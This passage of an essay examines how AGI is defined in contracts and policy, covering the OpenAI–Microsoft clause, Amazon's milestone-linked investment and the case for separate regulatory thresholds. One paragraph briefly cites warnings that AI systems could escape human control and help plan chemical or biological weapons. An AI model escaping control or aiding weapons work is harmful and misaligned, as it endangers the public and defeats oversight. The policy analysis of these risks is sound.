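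On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that its terms no longer depended on AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed this when he made his AGI claim in September.

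The September claims therefore had no effect on this contract, though they might have a few months earlier. Between October 2025 and April 2026, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's lawyers would presumably have asked whether "we are now in the AGI era" counted as one. With the clause gone, OpenAI's president, Brockman, could call a model AGI without contractual consequences. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman had nothing to lose by using it that way.

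### Amazon's investment

Another large payment may have depended on AGI. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due at once. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the other $35 billion would follow if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public. The companies were still negotiating at the time of the report.

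Amazon has not revealed the milestones in the final contract. According to its filing, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), Amazon must buy the remaining shares upon "OpenAI meeting specified milestones" or a public listing, whichever comes first. It could also buy them at any time. GeekWire reports that the filing redacts the definition of the milestone, and that Amazon would have five business days to buy all the remaining shares once the milestone was met.

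Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That description fits the Microsoft clause better than the reported Amazon one, under which OpenAI reaching AGI would release $35 billion, not end the deal. His remark therefore neither confirms nor refutes the Amazon report.

Amazon's commitment was to expire on 31 December 2028. If the milestone was AGI, a cognitive definition might have been met by then, but one that included most manual work or hands-on care probably would not have been. Without a public listing either, Amazon would then have owed nothing more.

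Amazon paid early, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason. The $13.7 billion was probably voluntary, because under the terms in the February filing Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares at once if OpenAI had met a milestone. The last instalment could have been voluntary too, or OpenAI could have met the secret milestone. The September claims can't have triggered the payment, because Amazon disclosed on 31 July, a month before Astra's release, that it had finished paying.

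### What could go wrong with a late or an early definition

The choice of definition would matter much more if governments tied new rules to AGI. Safeguards tied to a definition that AI meets late could start only after AI has caused harms that don't require a robot. METR's 2025 briefing warns that AI could help people attack computer networks, develop biological weapons or manipulate public opinion, and that AI systems could escape human control. It adds that weaker systems could pose all of these risks to a lesser degree before AGI. In one evaluation the briefing cites, evaluators compared plans for making chemical and biological weapons, and preferred those written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to experts' plans 72% of the time.

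Turning a plan for a weapon into a weapon still takes laboratory work, but people can do that work themselves, so a government that waits to act until robots can do it will have waited too long. Automated AI research needs even less physical work, because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers.

As a rough example of how long the delay could be, suppose cognitive AGI arrives in 2028 and a reliable household robot in 2032, the year Metaculus forecasters expected in late 2025. Hands-on care might take another five years, until 2037. If a law required strong protection against theft of AI models only once AGI arrived, and defined AGI to include care, the protection would start nine years after machines had matched people at mental work.

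A definition that is met early creates a different problem for labour and care policy. If the government in the same example took the arrival of cognitive AGI in 2028 as a sign that it needed fewer nurses, it might close training places that year. Nurses take about three years to train, so hospitals would have fewer new nurses from about 2031, and reopening the places would not help quickly. No robot could wash or lift patients until 2037, and manufacturers would then need years to build enough robots.

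But waiting for robots would be equally wrong for many other workers. An accountant who loses her job to software in 2028 needs help then, even if machines can't yet bathe a patient. A single date would therefore work badly even for labour policy.

### Separate thresholds for separate purposes

Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each policy to the evidence most relevant to it. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do and whether that changes an existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Workforce policy can respond to labour market effects such as job losses and changes in productivity. Sarma and colleagues also suggest signs, none involving robots, that should make planners reconsider a long timeline. Examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks unaided, or substantially automating more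 than half of AI research.

The table applies this approach to the abilities that definitions of AGI combine. The triggers are illustrations.

| Purpose | Possible trigger | Does it need a robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect computer networks | AI breaks into a well-defended test network unaided | No |
| Slow automated AI research | AI does most of a laboratory's research | No |
| Support displaced office workers | Employment or pay falls sharply in an occupation | No |
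| License household robots | A robot works unsupervised around people | Yes |
| Reduce human staffing in care homes | Robots match carers' accident rates over many thousands of transfers | Yes |
| Regulate companion chatbots | Many people rely on them for emotional support | No |

Separate thresholds let a legislature act on hacking without first deciding whether intelligence needs a body. They also make mistakes easier to correct. If a government sets the trigger for household robots too low, it can raise that trigger without weakening the rules on cyberattacks.

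The abilities that trigger a law or contract can be hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues point out that models often reach the top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and that test questions leak into training data. A law that named a particular benchmark could soon be useless, so it would be better for the law to describe the ability and let an agency replace the tests. Some triggers also depend on information that only the companies have, such as how much of their research AI does. A company has little reason to publish that figure if passing 50% would bring new restrictions.

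There is still a reasonable case for keeping a single term. Governments that would never agree on 20 technical thresholds might agree on one, and voters and legislators can follow a debate about AGI or superintelligence more easily than one about the success rate on a test network. The October 2025 statement brought together people with very different worries partly because it asked for one thing. With separate thresholds, a company could also keep its system just below each one, whereas a regulator responsible for a single overall threshold could look at the whole system.

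This argument works only if the people who use the term mean the same thing by it. OpenAI and Microsoft had expensive lawyers, a shared commercial interest and only two parties to satisfy, yet they went from an undefined term to a reported profit test, then a panel, and finally calendar dates. Nearly 200 governments would find it harder to agree on a definition, especially since a country that exports robots and a country short of nurses would want different ones. The term has worked better where meeting the definition has no automatic consequences, as in the defence act, where it gives a committee a rough idea of what to consider.

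A law could keep some of the advantages of both approaches by giving one name to a list of dangerous abilities and applying the same safeguards as soon as a system has any of them. The Sanders–Casar definition works this way, though with only two entries. Legislators could add physical abilities to the list without delaying protection against the others. This would suit safeguards such as testing and security, which a government wants in place before the first serious danger. It would be a poor basis for decisions about care staff, because a model's ability to break into computers is no reason to employ fewer nurses.
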